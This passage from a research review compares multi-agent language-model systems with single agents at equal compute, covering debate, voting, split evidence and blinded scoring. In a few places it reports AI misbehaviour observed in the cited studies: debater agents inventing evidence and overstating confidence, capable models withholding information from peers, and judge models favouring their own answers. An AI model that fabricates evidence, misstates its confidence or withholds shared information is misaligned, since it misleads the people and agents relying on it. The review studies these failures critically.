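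The open models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can count their tokens directly. At the 10,000-token limit on MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model got 41.7% of questions right working alone, using 724 thinking tokens per question, and 36.0% right in debate, using 2,506. The single agent did better with less than a third of the thinking tokens, which is stronger evidence against debate than the same accuracy gap at equal token use would have been.

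### Short questions and long tasks

An agent that repairs a large program or researches a market can read and write millions of tokens, so results from a test capped at 10,000 thinking tokens may not apply to such work.

A higher token cap would probably not have changed Tran and Kiela's results. Their single agents typically stopped after about 700 to 1,700 tokens, and accuracy barely rose beyond a budget of 2,000. When Tran and Kiela removed the cap and ran five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue, the single agent matched or beat the sequential scaffold each time. The newest version, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% in the scaffold.

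But this defence works because the questions are short. An agent on a long task has to find what matters among a lot of old text, files and tool results, and MuSiQue hardly tests that. Tran and Kiela's data suggest that the ranking can change when a model struggles with its context. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with a mask symbol, the sequential scaffold got 23.1% right and the single agent 22.0%. Their experiments also didn't include tools. Their result is therefore good evidence about questions that a model can answer in a page or two of reasoning, but weak evidence about long tasks such as a week's worth of programming.

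### A vote among the debaters' opening answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Their control was a vote among the agents' opening answers, which every debate already contains. Five agents answered questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. One set of runs used Qwen2.5-7B and another used Llama 3.1 8B.

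Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the fourteen results. A single run got 67.0% right, a vote over five samples got 74.7%, and a two-round debate got 71.5%. The debate seems to add 4.5 points over a single run, but it scores about three points lower than the vote, which needs only the first part of the same debate.

Much of this loss comes from arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B got 99% of the arithmetic questions right with voting and 76% with debate. On the other six benchmarks, voting led debate by an average of only 1.2 points across both models. More rounds of debate did not help, as five-round debates averaged 69.1% over all seven benchmarks.

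Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with two theorems, the first of which is about voting. Suppose a question has four options, and a model picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. A single answer is usually wrong, but a vote over five samples, with ties broken at random, is right 51% of the time because the wrong votes are split among three options. Adding more samples makes the right answer more likely to win, since the model picks it more often than any other option.

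In general, let K be the number of options, N the number of samples, and Δ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most common wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

probability that the vote is right ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

In the example, K is 4 and Δ is 0.2, so the formula applies above 100 samples and guarantees at least 99% accuracy at 1,000. Real votes do better than this minimum. The formula also requires the right answer to be the model's most common one.

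The second theorem, about debate, in effect treats an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball. After a round of debate, it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it heard.

Suppose each agent's urn starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so that each agent is right 60% of the time. If an agent adds a ball for each of five answers, including its own, three of the five will be right on average. Its urn will then hold an average of nine right balls out of fifteen, which is still 60%. In any one debate, all five answers may be right, which raises the share to 73%, or all may be wrong, which lowers it to 40%. Over many debates, these gains and losses average out to zero. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

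The urn model assumes much of what a supporter of debate would dispute. Its agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a sound argument for the right answer has no more influence than a poor argument for a wrong one. If real models can recognise the better argument, the theorem does not apply to them. The more persuasive evidence is that the individual agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round in the actual debates.

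The final vote was likely worse than the opening one because the agents copied one another. Flat individual accuracy does not by itself explain the drop. A vote among five independent answers can cancel out random mistakes, but once most agents have adopted the same answer, the vote is little better than asking one agent.

If this account is right, a debate needs a way to favour right answers over wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tried a version in which an agent that gave the right answer had to keep it, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from about 71% to 82.9%. So the agents found right answers during debate but could not tell which ones to keep. A practical version, in which agents adopted the majority's last answer 30% of the time, raised the two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%,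 just under the plain vote's 76.9%.

Giving the agents different personas had mixed effects. A team that included a doctor and a psychologist got 84.2% of medical questions right by debating and 82.4% by voting. On school mathematics, a different team got 80.3% by debating and 93.7% by voting. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose two other remedies: more diverse opening answers, and agents whose stated confidence matches how often they are right.

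### Teams designed by software

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks in which software designs the team of agents. Some search for a good design before the test, while others choose one for each question. The baseline was a vote over five samples from one model. Some tasks were longer than MuSiQue's. SWE-Bench Lite requires repairing real software, and BrowseComp-Plus requires finding answers scattered across 100,000 documents. The tests also included GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and HLE-Maths, which has very hard mathematics questions.

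The table compares the vote with the most accurate of the six frameworks on each benchmark, all running on GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Vote: right | Vote: cost | Best framework | Right | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.4% | $46 | MaAS | 87.0% | $39 |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9% | $116 | MAS-Zero | 38.2% | $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 57.1% | $286 | DyLAN | 56.0% | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% | $67 | MaAS | 81.6% | $126 |

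The vote beats the best of six frameworks three times out of four, even when that best framework is picked with hindsight. Some of the other frameworks cost far more than the vote and scored lower. On BrowseComp-Plus, MAS-Zero cost $1,370 and got 71.6% right, while a single chain-of-thought answer cost $13 and got 83.3%, so the vote was hardly worth its price on that benchmark either.

The abstract's statement that these systems "consistently underperform" the vote is too strong. On HLE-Maths, five of the six frameworks beat the vote with GPT-5, and one of them, MAS-Orchestra, gained 3.7 points but cost about a quarter more. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat the vote at a lower cost with two other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it scored 87.3% for $57, against the vote's 83.1% for $87, although the score gap is seven questions out of 166 in a single run.

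Two features of the method also favour the vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best of several scores for the baseline, so its accuracy includes some luck. The frameworks' costs also include the search for a team design, spread over a test of fewer than 300 questions. For a company that designs a team once and then uses it on a million questions, the search would add very little to the cost of each question. The figure of "up to 10x more expensive" therefore overstates the running cost of frameworks that search only once.

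The most useful part of the study may be its analysis of how the systems behaved, which shows why so much extra computation improved results so little. DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so they had nothing to discuss. Replacing its physicist, chemist and biologist with general assistants raised accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. Another framework, AFlow, can in principle generate elaborate workflows, but half of the 14 it selected ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is almost the same as the baseline.

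One hand-designed team of agents did far better than the vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues built it for a task that requires finding share prices in long tables and working out which investor first reached a profit target. One agent identifies the parts of the problem, others extract prices and calculate profits for each investor, and an ordinary Python program directs the work and makes the final comparison. With GPT-5, the result was 96.5% to 57.0%, the gap mentioned earlier as a case of unequal tools because the single model had no such program. The team cost $555 to run, and the vote cost $478. With GPT-4o, the two scored almost the same, at 22.6% and 22.1%.

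### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined the four studies above with five others and extracted 516 multi-agent configurations, each consisting of one system, one model and one benchmark. On average, the scaffolds were 3.2 points less accurate than one greedy answer and 4.2 points less accurate than sampled or resource-matched baselines.

Scaffolds score lower on average than even a single greedy answer, mostly because of Zhang and colleagues' debates. Those debates supply 180 of the 358 comparisons with a greedy answer and average 5.8 points below it. In the remaining studies, the average difference is only about half a point.

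Comparing the same systems against both baselines shows the effect of the baseline more fairly. In 318 cases, a study reported both a greedy and a sampled baseline. The scaffold beat the greedy answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's main estimate, only 15 of the 53 wins were large enough to distinguish from chance even against the greedy answer.

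Most of the baselines behind the 4.2-point loss drew several samples without any check on how much compute each side used, so that figure doesn't estimate what happens at equal compute. Against baselines with a matched resource, the average loss was 1.2 points, and those comparisons come from only two studies, one of them Tran and Kiela's. In this collection, the average gain therefore disappears at equal compute, but the results don't show that communication between agents does much damage.

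The audit also includes a statistical model that allows for differences between studies. If baseline accuracy is 70%, the model's central estimate for a scaffold is about 66%. The 95% range for a new study is about 58% to 73%, so past results can't show whether the next scaffold will beat the baseline.

The nine studies also don't represent the field. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol, and six of the nine are audits by researchers who set out to question multi-agent claims. Adding more papers by inventors of scaffolds would raise the average but might not make it more accurate. The audit has both kinds of evidence for only one method. The paper that introduced the method reported a gain of 8.9 points over its own baselines, and a later audit found a loss of 2.4 points.

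### A debate against sixteen samples

Published studies match resources in many different ways, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment that measured tokens directly. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 250 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Every agent received the same information. For the baseline, the model answered each question 16 times independently, which gave a curve of voting accuracy against tokens used.

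Five agents debating for three rounds got 56.7% right, 1.5 points below the curve at the same number of tokens (95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above). The debate used more tokens than all 16 samples together, so the 1.5-point gap assumes that more samples would not have improved the vote. A later run with 24 samples made that assumption unnecessary, and the gap grew to 2.6 points. A mixture-of-agents did worse, at 7.2 points below the curve (interval from 11.8 to 2.8 points below).

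Debate also made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. They ended unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. This is more worrying than the small difference in accuracy for anyone who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to use.

These results come from one small model without a thinking mode. The interval for debate is wide. It excludes an advantage of more than 3.5 points but not one of a point or two.

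### Gains at equal run time

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that debate and mixture-of-agents beat voting over a single model's answers at comparable budgets. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and varied the number of samples in a vote, the agents and rounds in a debate, and the models and layers in a mixture-of-agents. One chain-of-thought answer was right 64.3% of the time. The best vote reached 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

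They defined each system's budget as the time it would occupy the hardware, rather than as tokens or money. They estimated this from the number of arithmetic operations and the time needed to move the model's weights from memory to the processor. They then compared the systems on a plot of accuracy against estimated time, instead of giving each pair exactly the same budget.

The choice of unit matters because a processor can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. Reading therefore adds little to estimated run time, although agents that read one another's answers do a lot of it. The best mixture-of-agents makes 16 calls, 11 of which read five earlier answers each. Its estimated run time was about 20 times that of one chain-of-thought answer. If prompts had 600 tokens and answers 400, as in the earlier debate example, the mixture would use as many tokens as 38 samples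 from a single model.

The unit used to count compute probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Voting levelled off at around ten samples, so a vote over 38 would be unlikely to do much better. A smaller mixture-of-agents, with three writers and one combining call, also keeps its advantage when compute is counted in tokens. It gets 70.1% right. If all answers are equally long, its four calls use fewer tokens than seven samples, whatever the length of the prompt, and the best vote used ten samples. Under the PACE rule, a scaffold deserves credit for the gain if it beats a baseline that had a larger budget.

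Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of about three points either way. Comparing systems on the same questions is more precise than those margins suggest, but if two systems differed in correctness on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would still be about 1.2 points. By that estimate, the 1.3-point gain for debate could easily be chance, while the 2.7-point gain for mixture-of-agents is somewhat more than two standard errors. Picking the best version of each system also adds some luck to the scores, and the scaffolds had two settings to vary while voting had one. Similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model support the gains. Wunderlich and colleagues qualify their own advice, however, by saying that voting remains the most practical choice when compute is limited to three times that of a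 single answer or less.

The debate results are compatible, since a gain of 1.3 points lies well inside Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's interval. But the mixture-of-agents results conflict, and model size can't fully explain why. Wunderlich and colleagues repeated their tests with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, the same model and exam on which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a loss of 7.2 points. They recommend using one more model than layers, and two of the three versions built that way were again among the most efficient systems they tried.

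The studies may disagree partly because they treat failed answers differently. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted a call as wrong if it ran out of tokens or gave no readable answer. Wunderlich and colleagues ended every run by taking the listed option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so every run produced an answer. Losing one of 16 samples to a formatting error may not change the result of a vote, but a mixture-of-agents takes its answer from the last call, so a formatting error there loses the whole answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has released the logs, so someone could count how many of the lost points came from unreadable answers and how many from wrong ones.

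## When can several agents do what one cannot?

Several agents can do better than one when each holds evidence the others lack, when a single model handles a long or mixed context badly, when something outside the models checks their work, or when different models make different mistakes. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela argue for single agents using the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Each of the four conditions breaks an assumption in their argument.

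### Messages cannot add information

Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much reading C reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the agents make M from C alone, perhaps with some randomness,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

In words, the messages cannot hold more information about the answer than the context does.

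Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug is safe for a woman on warfarin, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone reads her record. If the record settles the question, it holds one bit of information about the answer. One agent then summarises the record for another and leaves out the deciding fact one time in ten, so the summary holds 0.9 bits on average. An ideal reader would always answer correctly from the record, but only 95% of the time from the summary, because it has to guess when the fact is missing.

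Tran and Kiela extend this to accuracy in general. A single agent with the whole context C could write the same message M itself and then apply whatever rule the second agent applies to it. The best possible predictor that sees C therefore makes no more errors than the best possible predictor that sees only M.

The proof is sound but applies to ideal predictors. An ideal predictor can write a summary and then ignore the record, whereas a real model still has the record in its context, which can make its answer worse. Real models also benefit from computation that adds no information. For example, two numbers determine their product, but a model is more likely to get the product right if it writes out the long multiplication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same evidence, and points out that it doesn't show whether debate or voting does better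 at equal tokens, since exchanging messages is one way to spend extra computation. Only experiments can settle that, and the matched-budget tests mostly favoured the single model.

The inequality also can't explain why talking sometimes hurts in the many debates where every agent keeps the full question and reads the messages as well. No agent loses information in those debates, so the inequality explains only why talking might not help.

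### When one model uses its context badly

If a model uses its context poorly, it is in effect working from a degraded version of C. The inequality does not imply that this degraded version holds more information than the messages do, so a scaffold that reads the context in small pieces could perform better.

Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context in four ways, using Qwen3 with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced words with random ones, the single agent led at 30% damage, but the sequential scaffold led clearly at 70%. The masking test mentioned earlier gave a similar but weaker reversal. When they deleted text, the single agent was slightly ahead even at the heaviest level, and when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, it stayed ahead throughout. Adding irrelevant sentences probably comes closest to the conditions of an ordinary long document, so the results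 only weakly support using several agents on long documents. The test also damaged the text that both systems read, whereas the theory concerns a single model that misreads an intact text.

Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences on hospital tasks. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, they gave language models batches of 5 to 80 tasks, including finding cancer abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. The single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the scaffold, an orchestrator sent each task to a worker with one tool and then merged the replies.

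Across four models, the scaffold's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3% as the batch grew from five tasks to eighty, while the single agent's fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. The strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, stayed between 91.4% and 96% in the scaffold at every batch size, but alone it dropped from 96% to 33.9%.

The scaffold also used far fewer tokens with GPT-4.1-mini, about 60,000 for eighty tasks compared with 3.9 million for the single agent, which is the "65-fold" saving in the abstract. This is probably because an agent working through a batch in one conversation rereads the earlier tasks at every turn, so its token use grows roughly with the square of the batch size. Going from five tasks to eighty, a 16-fold increase, multiplied the single agent's tokens by 156, which is much closer to 256 (16 squared) than to 16. The scaffold used about 750 tokens per task at either size. It took three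 times as long as the single agent with five tasks, but only about a third as long with eighty.

The gain came with fewer tokens, so extra compute can't explain it. But the baseline was weak, because nothing requires a hospital to put eighty unrelated tasks into one conversation. The study has no arm in which an ordinary program makes a fresh call to one agent for each task, with all the tools available and no messages between calls. If that arm also got about 65% right with eighty tasks, the whole benefit would come from separate contexts, and the orchestrator would add nothing. If it scored lower, choosing a tool for each worker would probably explain the difference. Klang and colleagues credit the division of tasks, which a simple loop can do. The data processing inequality is no objection to this division, since the other 79 tasks hold no information about the one at hand.

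Formatting errors may also explain some of the single agent's collapse. Many large batches with Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B failed without returning the structured output the scoring program needed. GPT-4.1-mini's decline suggests a real effect beyond this, but the pooled figure of 16.6% probably exaggerates it.

Research on an open question can also require more text than fits in one context window, and using several agents lets a system apply more compute to it. Tran and Kiela summarise Anthropic's 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system as arguing that much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems comes from increased compute. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same account for a fifteenfold increase in tokens. The ability to use more compute may be a good reason to build such a system if the answers are worth the money.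 To show that coordination itself helps, Anthropic would need to compare its system with a baseline that uses as much compute, such as many separate research runs and one final call that combines their reports.

### Evidence split between agents

Communication most clearly helps when no agent has all the evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different toss of a fair coin and must say whether the total number of heads is odd (the exclusive-or, or XOR, of three bits). Knowing one or even two of the tosses doesn't help, because the total is still equally likely to be odd or even. If the agents vote without communicating, their accuracy stays at 50% however many answers each one samples. But the third agent can always answer correctly if the other two report their tosses to it.

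Medical cases can have the same structure. One agent might have the pharmacy record that lists warfarin, and another the message in which the patient asks about ibuprofen. Neither agent can identify the drug interaction from its own information.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether a debate could pool evidence of this kind. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, the decoy. Six further criteria together favoured the right candidate, and each copy saw two of them. The table shows the results on 200 questions.

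| Method | Right | Tokens per question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vote among agents with partial evidence (fitted curve) | 10.9% | up to 3,965 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guess | 25.0% | none |
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat the vote by 7.3 points (95% interval 2.4 to 12.2), but random guessing would have beaten both. The vote did badly because the shared criteria favoured the decoy, so adding votes only made the decoy more certain to win. A later test with 30 votes got 1% right. Someone who compared only debate and the vote could still report that communication works.

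Judging by the logs, the debate did so badly because agents rarely shared all their information and rarely abandoned the decoy once they agreed on it. All the agents disclosed all their private criteria on only 6% of questions. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time when the messages were irrelevant. The irrelevant messages seem to have pushed agents towards a random choice, which was better here than staying with the decoy.

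This was one small model on an artificial task, but larger models have the same difficulty. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 problems. In one problem, a town must evacuate by a bridge, a tunnel or a hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. Groups of agents got 30.1% of the problems right, while single agents with all the facts got 80.7%. Part of this gap is built in, because the researchers generated most of the problems by machine and kept those that GPT-4.1 could usually solve with all the facts and rarely with only some of them. But they did not choose problems by how well groups did after talking, so the groups' failure to recover the missing facts is a real finding.

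Human groups also fail to pool everything their members know. On three of the problems, they improved from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a private fact once another agent mentioned it, but rarely asked what the others knew. A simple communication protocol improved the results substantially. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a related problem in a game where agents lose nothing by sharing. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

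A developer whose evidence is split among agents should first check whether it has to stay split. If one model may read everything, that model is the right baseline. In the PACE test, such a model answered correctly five times as often as the debate and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Where privacy rules or access rights keep the evidence apart, several agents may be the only option, and the developer should measure how often each agent passes on the information that only it has.

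### Checks from outside the model

A test suite or a drug database can supply facts that were not in the context, so the inequality does not limit a system that consults one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how much such a verifier can change. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round of debate, a the chance that a wrong answer becomes right during the round, and b the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. Then

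change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

which is positive only if p is less than a/(a + b).

If a round corrects 20% of wrong answers (a) and spoils 10% of right ones (b), the break-even accuracy is 67%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains five points from the round, and one that starts at 80% loses four. A verifier that lets through 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones lowers a to 18% and b to 1%. The break-even accuracy then rises to about 95%, and the model that started at 80% gains 2.8 points.

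The formula treats a and b as fixed, though in a real debate they depend on what the other agents say. It still shows why discussion is riskier for a strong model, which has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. It also shows that the benefit comes from the verifier, so the single-agent baseline needs one too. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's exploratory test, agents with split evidence wrote Python code and a verifier checked it. Debate scored 8.7 points higher than the version with irrelevant messages on 80 problems, but the result was inconclusive because the interval ran from -1.3 to 18.8 points.

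### Models that make different mistakes

A second model adds information from its own training that the first model's context does not contain. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of models that looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. They calculated that taking the right verdict whenever either model had it would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. This is a generous standard because there are only two possible verdicts, so one model must be right whenever the two disagree, and even a pair of independent coin flips would achieve a 50% reduction.

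Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary debates waste this potential by giving agents the wrong goals. In a competitive debate, each agent must persuade a judge of an assigned position. Because its success depends only on the verdict and not directly on what it says, game theory allows an outcome in which the messages carry no information. In Chen and colleagues' transcripts, competing debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. In a debate that seeks consensus, agents drop disagreements that the judge could have used. Chen and colleagues instead propose ColMAD, which tells each agent to supply evidence the other has missed, quote the text exactly so that a program can check the quotation, and admit possible weaknesses in its own case.

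They also prove that the collaborative design does at least as well as the others. The proof is of little use, because it assumes that collaborating agents aim to inform the judge and compares the best outcome of collaboration with the worst outcome of competition. The experiments are more useful, and the table gives their average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 is a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to the share of wrong answers that the system flags. The model named first also acted as judge.

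| Pair | Better model alone | Collaborative | Consensus | Competitive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Collaboration beat the better model by about two points in three of the four pairs. It lost in the fourth, where GPT-4o-mini was paired with a much weaker model. Chen and colleagues report that collaboration also beat repeated sampling of either model at about 14,700 tokens, and a vote over both models with up to 28 calls. This is some of the better evidence for debate at a matched budget.

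A small rise in F2 could mean only that the pair flags more answers. If half of the answers contained mistakes, a checker that flagged every answer would get an F2 of 83.3. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, F1 rose from 74.9 to 76.3. Collaboration also cut the success rate of harmful requests from between 10% and 32% for the single models to between 0% and 0.3%. A system that refused everything would do the same, so readers need to know how many harmless requests were refused to judge this result.

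Using different models does not guarantee a gain. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the models' errors overlapped less, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined 67 models and found that on tasks with checkable answers, combinations rarely beat the best single model unless the system had a strong signal for which model to trust on each question.

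### Which tasks gained and which lost

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on tasks that require many steps and tools. A later version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), covers 260 configurations across up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five architectures. The architectures were a single agent, independent agents that never communicate, a centralised team with an orchestrator, a decentralised team whose members debate, and a hybrid of the last two. All used the same tools and prompts.

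The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed. The figures with "about" follow from relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent workers | Centralised team |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
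| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |

Teams gained by far the most on finance tasks. Analysts can study a company's filings, news and operations separately, so the work is easy to divide. Independent workers achieved about 70% of the centralised team's gain, which suggests that dividing the work helped more than coordinating it. Decentralised teams made small gains on web search (to 34.7%) and office tasks (to 66.4%).

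Performance fell most on PlanCraft, where every kind of team did worse than the single agent. Making an object there means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, in that order. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, the change in performance relative to the single agent was −0.3%.

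The evidence that teams did worse is stronger than the evidence that they did better, because the teams probably used more tokens than the single agent. Kim and colleagues say they matched the systems on iterations and reasoning tokens, but their figures for success per thousand tokens imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, and hybrid teams nearly five times. Under the PACE rule, a team that loses despite using more tokens has shown no gain, and the winning teams in finance still have to beat a single agent that is allowed as many tokens as they used.

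Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less when the single agent was already strong, with a turning point at about 45% accuracy. This rule correctly predicted the effect of a team for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. In the published abstract, they call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That caution seems right, because decentralised teams gained on WorkBench even though the single agent scored 63%.

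The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weak. In the preprint's regression, the interaction between single-agent accuracy and the number of agents represents the turning point, and it failed the stricter tests. Single-agent accuracy itself passed them with a positive sign, which means only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. Chance can also produce part of the pattern. The two benchmarks used to check the rule had 20 tasks per configuration, so each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. A single agent that got lucky would score above 45% and make the team look worse by comparison. Measuring the single agent's accuracy on one set of tasks and the team's gain on another would remove this problem.

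In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google blog post on an earlier version of the study, Kim and Liu (2026) describe architecture as a safety feature because independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures could easily mislead a buyer who cares about safety. They can't refer to wrong final answers, since the single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks. According to the preprint, they are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the logs. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

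## Who scores the outputs, and can the scorer be blinded?

People, judge models or test programs can score the outputs, and an evaluator can easily hide the system's name from any of them, though an answer's length and style often reveal its source anyway. This problem hardly arises with exam questions, which have an answer key, but it does when the scorer must use judgement, for example to decide whether advice about warfarin contains a serious error.

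### Raters, judge models and analysts

Blinding matters most for borderline answers, where the scorer's expectations can change the score. Suppose an answer tells the woman on warfarin that ibuprofen is "best avoided unless your doctor agrees". A pharmacist may accept this as a sufficient warning if she knows that a reviewer passed it, but mark it as a missing warning if she knows that a single model wrote it. If one answer in twenty is borderline like this, a scaffold that changes nothing will seem to cut the error rate by five percentage points. Drug trials also blind the patients, but a test on stored questions has no patients.

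Judge models need blinding too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Each set appeared once labelled as the judge's own selection and once as another language model's. The average score was about 4.9 under the first label and 4.5 under the second, regardless of who had chosen the ideas. All ten models gave higher scores under the first label. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) used a similar design with human readers, randomly labelling medical answers "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI".

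The analyst who turns scores into a result can also bias it, for example when deciding whether an unreadable answer counts as an error or what to do when two pharmacists disagree. The analyst should see the systems labeled only "system X" and "system Y" until those decisions are final.

### How an answer reveals its source

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On a subset of 200 questions, they compared rankings made with and without the names of the models that wrote the answers. A judge ranked its own answer an average of 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when the names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when they were shown. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias, probably because the judges were responding to the text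 of the answers.

A scaffold leaves many traces in the text it produces. A call that merges several drafts tends to produce a longer answer, a planner's subtasks may remain as headings, and a cautious reviewer may add hedges. Sometimes a remark such as "the revised version now includes" reaches the user.

Expert raters may recognise the source of an answer even when it is unlabelled. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked six diabetes specialists to rate 288 answers to patients' questions. A system running on GPT-5.1 wrote half of the answers and the specialists wrote the rest, but nobody rated their own. The specialists identified the source correctly in 80.7% of ratings, and in 87.5% of those where they made a definite guess. Length was a strong clue, since the system averaged 211 words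 and the specialists 73, despite a suggested length of 150 to 250. The system scored 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists 3.58. Word count did not explain the gap, but adjusting for it can't remove the effect of knowing who wrote each answer.

Answers from two systems running on the same model will look more alike than answers from a model and a doctor. An evaluator can make them more similar by asking both systems to fill in the same template, with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the warning signs to watch for. A program can then remove formatting and remarks about drafts or reviews. Having another model rewrite every answer in one style would hide more, but that model might drop a warning or correct an error, so a pharmacist would have to check a sample against the originals.

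Length is harder to hide from the scorer. Cutting long answers after the fact could remove the warning about bleeding, so both systems' instructions should include a word limit. But a limit also changes the scaffold, which may be safer because it has room for more warnings, so the evaluator can run the test with and without the limit. If the scaffold wins only without it, the evaluator can count specific warnings to see whether the extra words contained anything useful.

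The evaluator should also randomise the order of the answers separately for each question and ask raters to guess the source of each one. If the two sources are equally common, random guesses will be right half the time. A higher rate does not prove bias, because raters who expect the scaffold to be better will guess correctly whenever it is better. A cleaner check, done before rating starts, is to test whether a small program can tell the two systems apart from length, headings and stock phrases alone. If it can, the answers need further reformatting.

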